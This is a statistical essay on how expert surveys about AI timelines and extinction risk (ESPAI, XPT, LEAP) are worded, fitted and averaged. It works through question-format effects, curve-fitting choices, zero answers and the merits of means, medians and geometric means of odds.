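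Both explanations are plausible. Asking for a percentage encourages people to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. The "1 in X" format has no such minimum, but people often misjudge it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may treat a larger denominator as a larger risk and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who made that mistake would enter a larger X to express more worry.

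Grace doubts that ESPAI's 5% reflects beliefs this small. She argues that someone who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and that 5% is hard to explain this way. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, which are even harder to explain. People who have thought a lot about the issue have presumably encountered other rare events, yet they give somewhat higher answers than people who have thought about it less. Grace adds that she knows of only one study that found the effect, and that the lower answers might not be more reliable.

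Her first argument is weaker than it looks. The college graduates answered 5% in one format, but the same sample then gave a median of 1 in 15 million in another. Perhaps they had no settled estimate and made up a number that seemed suitably small on whatever scale they saw. The higher answers of people who have thought more about the risk are also weak evidence, since they may have thought more about it because they were already worried.

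Grace has a stronger case for doubting the lower answers. If the risk stayed constant, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. Mammal species typically last around a million years, without facing nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI. The 1 in 15 million figure is almost certainly too low, whether or not 5% is right.

The respondents were members of the public, which also matters because AI researchers are used to numbers and superforecasters have practice with small probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI in the XPT was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which is more than 100,000 times the graduates' second answer. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to matter less for the tournament's participants. A reader replied that the effect could be far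 smaller and still change the conclusion. If the "1 in X" format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 260,000. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

If the effect does extend to AI researchers, it could distort their median much more than their mean. On the extinction question with 1,321 answers, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%. If all of them really meant a number close to zero, the median would fall from 5% to almost zero. The mean would fall by less than three percentage points, from 16.2% to somewhere above 13%, because the high answers account for most of it. Whether those high answers should have so much influence is a separate question.

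### A predicted vote reported as a probability

A report can also misdescribe what its survey asked. The first LEAP report, by Murphy and colleagues, originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

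The difference can be large. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, starts with an expert who really does give rapid progress a 23% chance. Suppose that this expert expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%,

so an expert who believes 23% should answer 35%. The calculation also works in reverse. If an expert with the same expectations about the panel answers 23%, the implied probability of rapid progress is only about 5%. The predicted share equals the probability only in special cases, such as when the expert is sure that all of the panelists will agree and be right.

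Nobody can convert the 23% into an ordinary probability, because the survey did not collect each expert's expectations about the panel. Many respondents probably also missed the distinction between predicting votes and giving a probability. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The 23% is therefore likely a mixture of both kinds of answer.

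After readers objected, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast hard to score, whereas anyone can count votes. The institute also said that the error did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest. The blogger suggests asking for the probability directly, then adding a question about the panel that can be scored. That seems right, since most readers want the direct answer. It would also help in estimating harm. LEAP later asked how likely a catastrophe would be under slow and rapid progress, and combining those answers requires the probability of each scenario rather than a predicted vote share.

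LEAP still uses panel votes to settle some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, which asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave 80%, but the panelists who vote may set the bar higher or lower than the respondent does. The text describes the result correctly, but the heading above it says that most experts expect artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050, and leaves out the vote. The heading also omits that 2050 is the median date if the panel ever reaches that verdict, so the chance of it happening by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%.

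### Checks before comparing or pooling two surveys

These problems are easier to catch in the original questionnaire than in a summary of the results. Before putting two figures side by side, an analyst should:

1. Write out each event in full, with its cause, the threshold for harm, the deadline and anything respondents had to assume. For a threshold in money, find out whether losses from separate incidents add up.
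2. Confirm what kind of number respondents gave. It could be the probability of the event, the probability of a panel's verdict, or a predicted share of votes.
3. Compare medians with medians and means with means. ESPAI and the Delphi study have both published their data, so an analyst can calculate whichever is missing.
4. Look at the answer format, including any examples, the smallest answer people could easily give, and whether their answers had to add up to 100%.
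5. Look for a case in which one of the surveys asked similar people about nearly the same event in two ways. ESPAI's means of 9% and 16.2% suggest that a difference of several percentage points between two surveys could come from the questions alone.

ESPAI's median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment in the next 100 years is 5%, while the XPT AI experts' median for extinction alone by 2100 is 3%. The deadlines are only about two decades apart, but an average of 4% would describe neither event. The two groups might even agree about extinction, with ESPAI's respondents adding two percentage points for futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Unless the analyst can estimate how much of ESPAI's 5% is for those futures, it is better to report the two figures separately.

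## Turning answers about dates into one timeline

A survey question about whether something will happen takes one probability from each person, but a full answer about when it will happen is a curve showing the probability that it has happened by each year. Respondents can't write out a whole curve, so organizers ask for a few points, fill in the rest and combine the curves of many people. This process produced the widely quoted forecast from the 2023 ESPAI of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Other reasonable choices in this process would have produced dates from 2040 to 2116 from the same survey.

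### From three answers to a curve

ESPAI asked about timing in two formats, assigned at random. In the fixed-probability format, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year format, they gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last period was 40 years, a mistake in an earlier survey that the organizers kept for consistency.) Either way, each person supplied three pairs of year and probability, which Grace and colleagues processed as follows:

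1. Discard unusable answers, such as probabilities that fall as the years go by. A few people seem to have divided 100% among the three dates.
2. Fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, with two adjustable numbers, the shape and the scale. The fitting software picks the pair of numbers that minimizes the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve.
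3. Average the fitted curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities in each year.
4. Find the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

Consider a respondent who gives full automation of labor (FAOL) a 0% chance within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. These were the median answers in the fixed-year format. A gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 years fits them almost exactly. For a shape of 2, the probability that the event has happened within t years is

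F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/94) × (1 + t/94).

At 50 years this is 1 − 0.5875 × 1.532, or 10%. But a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, fits the answers just as well:

| | Stated | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Chance within 20 years | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance within 50 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance within 100 years | not asked | 29% | 24% |
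| Years until the chance is 50% | not asked | 158 | 229 |
| Years until the chance is 90% | not asked | 366 | 1,047 |

The respondent never gave a date for a 50% chance. The gamma curve puts it in 2181 and the lognormal in 2252, and the three answers give no reason to prefer either curve. The respondent may even believe that some jobs will never be automatable, in which case the true curve could level off at 40% and never reach 50%.

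The problem is much smaller for respondents given the fixed-probability format. Their median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma distribution with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those times, and the choice of curve mainly affects the estimates between them. The published date for a 50% chance of FAOL is 2116, which was 93 years after the survey. Respondents in the fixed-year half answered no questions about dates more than 50 years away, so their contribution to that date is extrapolated.

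A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses examined. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 5,000 to 1. The cause is the use of squared gaps, which treat an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. Adamczewski recommends minimizing the log loss instead, which for stated probabilities p and fitted probabilities q is

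−Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

This penalty grows steeply when the curve is close to certainty and the respondent isn't.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The format of the question affects the combined date far more than the choice of curve does. The 837 people who answered about HLMI in the fixed-year format gave a combined 50% date 34 years away, compared with 17 years for the 875 people in the fixed-probability format. The combined forecast of 2047 therefore depends on the organizers' decision to split the sample evenly. It would have been about 2040 if everyone had received fixed probabilities, and about 2057 if everyone had received fixed years.

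The gap already appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting doesn't explain it. The median respondent in one format gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent in the other gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-year format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, but they don't explain why. Part of the gap may arise because asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% presupposes that the event will happen. A doubter has to write "never", which hardly anyone did, while the fixed-year format lets a doubter enter a low number for every year. This can't be the main cause, because the gap also appears for milestones that few people doubt. In the fixed-year format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. In the other format,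 about 85% of respondents put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

People may also take a hint from the numbers in the question. Someone who sees "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may assume that the interesting period extends for decades, while someone who has to produce a number of years may start with a small round one. To test this, the organizers could randomly vary the years in the fixed-year format, such as 5, 10 and 20 for some people and 25, 50 and 100 for others. If the numbers act as hints, the second group's answers should imply later dates. Adding a "never" box to the fixed-probability format would test the first explanation. The organizers could also ask some people in both formats, show them any contradiction and see which answer they abandon.

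The effect distorts comparisons between rounds less, since every round used both formats. The combined 50% date for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. Even the longer of the two formats' 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. AI researchers almost certainly came to expect HLMI sooner during that year, although the survey is a poor guide to how far away they thought it was.

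### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI asked some respondents about HLMI, which covers every task, and others about FAOL, the point when machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so when HLMI arrives, FAOL should already be here or be very close. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. At 10%, the dates were 2027 and 2037. The gap at 50% exceeded sixty years in all three rounds.

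Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they list several candidates. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people answering about FAOL might have allowed for wars or economic collapse. In the fixed-year format, the mean probability within 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If the instruction were the whole explanation, and a disruption prevented full automation, respondents would need to have put the chance of such a disruption within a decade at about two-thirds, which hardly any AI researchers can have believed.

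The earlier questions are a more promising explanation. Before answering about FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's working day may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. The combined forecasts support this, since they put the automation of both surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI. Taken literally, these dates mean that machines would do every task better than people before they could do a surgeon's job. The word "all" in the definition of FAOL is therefore not the only reason for the later dates.

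Respondents may also see the two events as less closely connected than the definitions imply. A person could think that machines will be able to do each of a manager's tasks separately long before they can do the whole job for a year. Or respondents may read "every task" loosely. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review that reports the 69-year gap, describes HLMI as AI able to do most professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than the survey's.

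An experiment could separate these explanations by giving half of the FAOL respondents the instruction about scientific activity and, independently, leaving out the occupation questions for half. If the gap remained after both changes, the next step would be to interview people, asking them both questions and showing them their answers. They would either correct one answer, which would point to a framing effect, or explain why a job is harder to automate than its tasks.

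The survey's organizers also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the HLMI forecast of 24 years than the FAOL forecast of 93. This weakly supports the earlier date, because reaching human level in one research area falls short of automating everything, and the calculation ignores any acceleration.

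### Averaging years or averaging probabilities

Once each person has a curve, an analyst can average the probabilities in each year, as ESPAI did, or average the years at each probability. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one person's forecast is a bell curve centered on 2035 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and another's is centered on 2075 with a standard deviation of 9. Averaging their probabilities leaves half of the probability around each date. Averaging their years produces a single bell curve centered on 2055 with a standard deviation of 6, because for normal curves this method averages both the centers and the standard deviations, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains. This curve puts a 95% chance on the period from about 2043 to 2067, which both people thought unlikely. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the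 same contrast with another pair of normal curves.

The date midway between two people's forecasts can still be the best guess if they have made large errors in opposite directions. When they hold rival theories about AI, it is more likely that one of them is roughly right, and averaging their probabilities keeps some probability near each person's date.

Averaging years fails on ESPAI's data because some people answered "never", which the organizers coded as 100 million years. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was 457,000 years and the median was 50. Four answers of "never" among 875 would produce that mean. Without such answers, the problem is milder but doesn't disappear. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey that used the same two formats, includes a set of 248 dates from AI researchers. Their mean was 2074, although three-quarters were 2060 or earlier.

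With medians, it doesn't matter whether we combine years or probabilities. Adamczewski suspected that both methods give the same curve but had no proof. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proves it for any odd number of curves and credits the result to a 2013 paper by Hora and colleagues. For example, the median curve reaches 50% in the year when more than half of the individual curves have done so, which is also the median of the individual 50% dates.

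An averaged curve doesn't have this property. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe give these probabilities that a milestone will have happened:

| By | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 2040 | 95% | 40% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| 2045 | 98% | 50% | 20% | 56% | 50% |
| 2060 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Ana, Ben and Chloe's 50% dates are 2030, 2045 and 2060, so the median is 2045. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2040, when Ana's probability is 95%, Ben's is 40% and Chloe's is 15%. The average depends on how far each person is from 50%, while the median depends only on which side of 50% they are on. If Chloe decided the milestone was impossible, the median date would stay at 2045, but the averaged curve would reach 50% slightly after 2045 instead of in 2040.

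ESPAI's respondents resemble the original version of this example. In the fixed-probability format, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years away, but the averaged curve reached 50% after 17. Reporting 17 years as the typical researcher's answer would therefore be inaccurate.

### What Adamczewski's reanalysis changed

Adamczewski made three changes to the calculation. The first replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's points. The second took the median across respondents instead of the mean. The third pooled HLMI and FAOL into one forecast of when machines could do all tasks or occupations, drawing repeatedly from the smaller set of FAOL answers so that the two questions had equal weight. The first two rows below use the original method, and the last uses all three changes:

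| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for a 50% chance of FAOL comes from the reanalysis and differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The combined forecast hardly changed with the flexible curves, the log loss, or other standard families of curves, such as the Weibull distribution. This is surprising given how badly some gamma curves fit, and Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that the calculation averages probabilities. In the worked example, the gamma and lognormal curves disagreed by 71 years about the date of a 50% chance, but by only five percentage points about the chance within a century.

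Pooling moved the 50% date the most. The pooled date is 26 years later than the familiar HLMI figure and 37 years earlier than the FAOL figure. Switching from mean to median accounts for little of the shift, since it left the 50% dates for the two separate questions nearly unchanged.

Switching to the median had a large effect on the later part of the curve. A mean of the two original curves would reach 80% somewhere between 2110 and 2843, but the median curve reaches it in 2103. A minority who think full automation very unlikely can keep a mean below 80% for centuries, but they don't hold down a median once most people are confident. In the early years, the median lowers the curve because it leaves out a minority who expect automation soon. The median curve is therefore steeper and makes the group look more certain about the date.

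For FAOL, neither the mean nor the median describes a typical opinion well. The probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The mean falls between them, where few answers lie, and the median could jump from one cluster toward the other if a modest number of people changed their minds. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement. The geometric mean of odds couldn't be used without altering the data, because so many answers and fitted curves were at or indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. With all probabilities limited to between 10% and 90%, it gave roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean.

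One reason to pool the HLMI and FAOL dates is that a single figure would stop readers from picking the one they prefer. Adamczewski checked 20 papers citing the survey, and of the seven that reported either date, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Pooling also follows the survey's own practice, since the organizers already merge the two answer formats despite a twofold difference between them. But the pooled date of 2073 is a compromise between two groups who answered differently, and equal weighting assumes that both questions measure the same belief equally well. If thinking about particular jobs makes people more realistic, FAOL deserves more weight. It seems best to publish the pooled date only alongside the two separate ones.

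Adamczewski advises against reporting the 50% year alone, and suggests saying that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with the range of opinion. The middle half of respondents gave between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. This summary is clearly better than "experts expect it in 2047" because it shows that the experts disagree. However, some of the range comes from the questions, since the pooled respondents were asked about two differently worded events in two formats.

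### Timelines from 2026

All of these answers date from October 2023, and reanalyzing them can't show what experts think now. LEAP's eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, but asked about a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

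The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also considered agreement before 2100 80% likely, and their median year on that assumption was 2047.

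That is later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, even though LEAP's definition excludes physical work, tolerates some failures and allows a higher cost. The later date doesn't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023, because LEAP surveys different people and requires a product on the market and a majority of panelists who recognize it, while ESPAI asked only when HLMI would be feasible. LEAP's repeated questions suggest that experts have become less cautious. Those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale of technological importance.

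Even these forecasts may already be out of date. The same round asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the round closed, the evaluation group METR had published a result of 3.1 hours.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. The forecasters, from the AI Futures Project, now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the team member with the shortest timeline gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.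 Their date can't simply replace LEAP's, because the group is small and has long expected rapid progress, and the milestone covers only one occupation. But LEAP's experts answered six months before METR published its estimate, and some of them might give earlier dates now.

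## Choosing an average

The five members of the hypothetical panel put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their combined estimate ranges from 2.2% to 13.2%, depending on which common average an analyst uses.

### Four averages of one panel

The mean, or linear pool, is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. For this panel, it is 66.01%/5 = 13.2%. A linear pool can also give some people more weight than others, as long as the weights add up to 1. The median is the middle answer, 5%. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the answers from each end and averages the rest. Dropping the highest and lowest answers here leaves 1%, 5% and 10%, whose mean is 5.3%.

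The geometric mean of odds takes three steps:

1. Convert the answers to log odds: −9.21, −4.60, −2.94, −2.20 and 0.
2. Average them, which gives −3.79.
3. Convert the average back to a probability: 1/(1 + e^3.79) = 2.2%.

Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives the same result. Statisticians call the general method logarithmic pooling. Using odds matters because geometric means of the probabilities themselves may not add up to 100%. For this panel, they give a 1.9% chance of extinction and an 84.2% chance of no extinction, which add up to 86%. With odds, the two figures are 2.2% and 97.8%.

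Changing one answer at a time shows what each average responds to:

| Panel | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 13.2% | 5.3% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Lowest answer is 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5.3% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Lowest answer is 0% | 13.2% | 5.3% | 5% | 0% |
| Highest answer is 90% | 21.2% | 5.3% | 5% | 3.4% |

If the most skeptical of five people says one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the mean of their probabilities barely changes, but the geometric mean of their odds falls by more than half. A careless high answer distorts the mean more, although one person can never move it by more than 20 percentage points. Taking the geometric mean of odds amounts to averaging log odds, and one person can move that average by any amount.

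### Answers of zero

The log odds of 0% are minus infinity, so a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, unless someone else answers 100%. In that case the mean is undefined. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) calls this a deadlock and suggests keeping every probability within limits such as 0.1% and 99.9%.

Zeros occur in surveys of AI risk. In the XPT, seven participants gave exactly 0% for extinction from AI by 2100. Among the others, one in twenty gave less than about one in a million.

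The two usual repairs are to drop the zeros or to raise them to some small floor. If the lowest answer on the hypothetical panel is 0% instead of 0.01%, the results are:

| Treatment of the zero | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Drop it | 8.1% |
| Raise it to 1% | 5.4% |
| Raise it to 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Raise it to 0.01% | 2.2% |
| Raise it to 0.0001% | 0.9% |

The estimate changes ninefold depending on how the analyst handles the zero, and the panel's answers don't determine which row is right. Dropping the zero is the hardest option to defend, because it excludes the most skeptical panelist on the basis of their skepticism.

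The problem shrinks in larger panels. If a share z of the answers sits at the floor, making the floor ten times smaller divides the combined odds by 10^z. This divides the odds by 1.6 if one person in five is at the floor, but only by about 1.1 in the XPT, where seven of roughly 170 participants answered zero. A high floor can also erase the difference between methods, as it did when Adamczewski limited ESPAI's probabilities to between 10% and 90%. With the same limits, the hypothetical panel's geometric mean of odds would be 14.7%, higher than its plain mean.

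The answer format can help the analyst choose a floor for answers of 0%. Someone who types 0% into a box that takes only whole numbers may mean anything below 0.5%, so a floor of about 0.1% is reasonable. A superforecaster who could have typed 0.001% but chose zero presumably means something smaller. Either way, the analyst should publish the result for several floors.

### What each average assumes

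The mean is exactly right if one respondent's view of the world is correct, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell whose it is. Each of the five views then has a one-in-five chance of being the correct one, and the overall probability is

0.2 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2%.

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on these grounds. Allard and colleagues describe the same calculation as picking a source at random and then drawing an event from its distribution. They consider it a poor fit for geology, where a core sample and a seismic survey each give partial information about the same rock.

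Averaging log odds suits the geologist's situation better. It treats each answer as made up of a starting point, the strength of the evidence, and the person's error in reading that evidence. If everyone has the same evidence and is as likely to overstate its strength as to understate it, the errors tend to cancel in the average. If people hold separate pieces of evidence, averaging isn't enough, because independent evidence should add up. Dietrich and List (2014) make the same distinction in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommending geometric pooling when opinions rest on shared information and multiplying probabilities when they rest on private information.

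Ideally, an analyst would treat the experts' answers as data and apply Bayes' rule, using a model of how each expert reached theirs. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart found conditions under which this gives the same result as geometric pooling, but they describe those conditions as restrictive.

Using the median requires no assumption about why people disagree. It is the middle answer, so a panel answering 0%, 0%, 5%, 99% and 99% has the same median, 5%, as the hypothetical panel. This limits the effect of careless answers at either end, but it also limits the effect of extreme answers given for excellent reasons.

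These assumptions lead to very different estimates when a panel has two camps. Karger's skeptics put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group at 25%. If exactly one camp is right and each is equally likely to be, the risk is the arithmetic mean, about 12.6%. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.8%, which would make sense if both camps had misread the same evidence by equal amounts in opposite directions. The first assumption seems closer to how people argue about AI, since they often disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI system would be. But it also rules out the possibility that both camps are wrong.

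Another reason to use the mean is its effect on decisions. Suppose a safety program is worth its cost if the risk exceeds 1%, and two equally credible advisers put the risk at 10% and 0.001%. The program would go ahead under the mean, which is 5%, but not under the geometric mean of odds, which gives 0.1%. If the skeptical adviser lowers their estimate to one in a billion, the geometric mean falls much further, even though the other adviser may be no less likely to be right.

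The usual reply is that an extreme answer deserves attention because a sensible person wouldn't give it without strong evidence. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested this idea with a simulation in which experts watch the same process but stop at different random times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings, and its advantage was larger when the process was more volatile.

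The blog post has a good counterexample, though. Two experts predict the sequence of 20 coin flips. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert is claiming remarkable knowledge, even though 10% looks like the more moderate number. How much evidence an answer implies depends on the person's initial view. Someone who starts out thinking that new technologies almost never endanger humanity needs a lot of evidence to reach 10%, but hardly any to say 0.01%.

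Sometimes the right average depends on facts that the answers don't contain. Another reader imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket well worth buying, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Someone else used the same ten numbers in an example where the mean is the better choice. This time the ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine base their estimates on the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

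### What the theorems establish

When exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities in a combined forecast should add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three such outcomes. Each expert assigns 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The mean is a third for each outcome, which adds up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds is 32.5% for each, which adds up to slightly over 97%. The median is 25% for each, which adds up to only 75%.

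An analyst can rescale the combined probabilities to add up to 100%, but the result for one outcome then depends on whether the survey also asked about the others. Dietrich and List present a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, that explains why this dependence is hard to avoid. With more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools (weighted arithmetic averages) give coherent probabilities, preserve any probability that everyone agrees on, and make the combined probability of each event depend solely on people's probabilities for that event. The last property prevents an organizer from changing one result by adding or removing other questions.

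Logarithmic pooling does better when new evidence arrives. Suppose that all five panelists see an accident that they agree is ten times more likely if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten. An analyst can combine the revised answers, or combine the original answers and then revise the result:

| | Revise, then combine | Combine, then revise |
|---|---|---|
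| Mean | 37.5% | 60.3% |
| Median | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.4% | 18.4% |

Statisticians call a rule externally Bayesian if combining the judgments and then updating on shared new evidence gives the same result as updating each judgment first and then combining them. Allard and colleagues find this property very compelling. They credit *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) with showing that logarithmic pooling is the only rule that has this property and also meets a few structural conditions. One of those conditions rules out interaction between the sources. This excludes the median, because whether one person's answer affects it depends on what the others said.

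The mean's failure is less serious than it looks in the table. If one panelist is right and nobody knows which, the accident is evidence about which one it is. The panelist who said 50% thought such an accident much more likely than the panelist who said 0.01% did, so the first panelist's weight should rise from 20% to about 50%. Averaging the revised answers with the revised weights gives 60.3%, and the order of averaging and revising no longer matters. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way to find the truth. That seems right if the weights stay fixed, but too harsh if they change with the evidence.

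Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated. The average is underconfident. Of the two calibrated forecasters described earlier, one always said 20%, and the other said 60% on 20 questions and 10% on the other 80. Their mean forecast is 40% on those 20 questions, where events happened 60% of the time, and 15% on the other 80, where events happened 10% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.13, worse than the better forecaster's 0.12.

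Switching to the geometric mean of odds barely helps here, since it gives 38% and 14%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends the result to forecasts of quantities and argues that the median and other measures of central tendency have the same fault.

In the theorem, "underconfident" means that the average is too close to the rate at which such events normally happen, not too close to 50%. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the correction should raise the forecast. So the theorem gives no reason to think that the panel's 13.2% is too high. If the right baseline for extinction is below 13.2% and the panelists are calibrated, their mean is more likely to be too low. But nobody knows whether people who forecast extinction are calibrated, and if they are overconfident, the mean's closeness to the baseline may be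 a useful correction.

No rule has all the attractive properties. Only linear pools give the same probability for an event whether the analyst combines forecasts of that event alone or of a larger set of outcomes, and Allard and colleagues note that linear pools are externally Bayesian only when one person has all the weight. Genest similarly found that the only rule satisfying two appealing axioms together is one that ignores all but one of the opinions.

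Some attractive properties of an averaging rule, such as preserving independence, may not be worth having. Suppose that one person gives two accidents a 10% chance each, another gives them 50% each, and both people consider the accidents independent. Their means are 30% for each accident and 13% for both, but two independent 30% events would both happen only 9% of the time. The averaged forecast therefore links the accidents, although neither person does. The link makes sense in this case, because the first accident would be a sign that the more worried person is right. Genest and Zidek, like Allard and colleagues, concluded that it was unreasonable to require a rule to preserve independence. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, say that no single strategy works on every occasion, and they judge the rules by the purposes they serve as well as by their axioms.

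### The Metaculus comparison

If theory can't settle the matter, perhaps results can. Advocates of the geometric mean of odds rely heavily on data from Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts. A comparison of 847 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, half of which had at least 78 forecasters, gave these scores:

| Average | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log score, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, equal weights | Log score, equal weights |
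|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better for both scores. The geometric mean of odds scores best in every column. It also beat the mean and the median in a 2014 study by Satopää, Ungar and others, which covered 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters.

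Replacing the mean with the geometric mean of odds improved the Brier score by only 0.006 to 0.008, while giving more weight to recent forecasts improved it by 0.013 to 0.016. Discounting stale forecasts therefore deserves more of an analyst's time than choosing an average.

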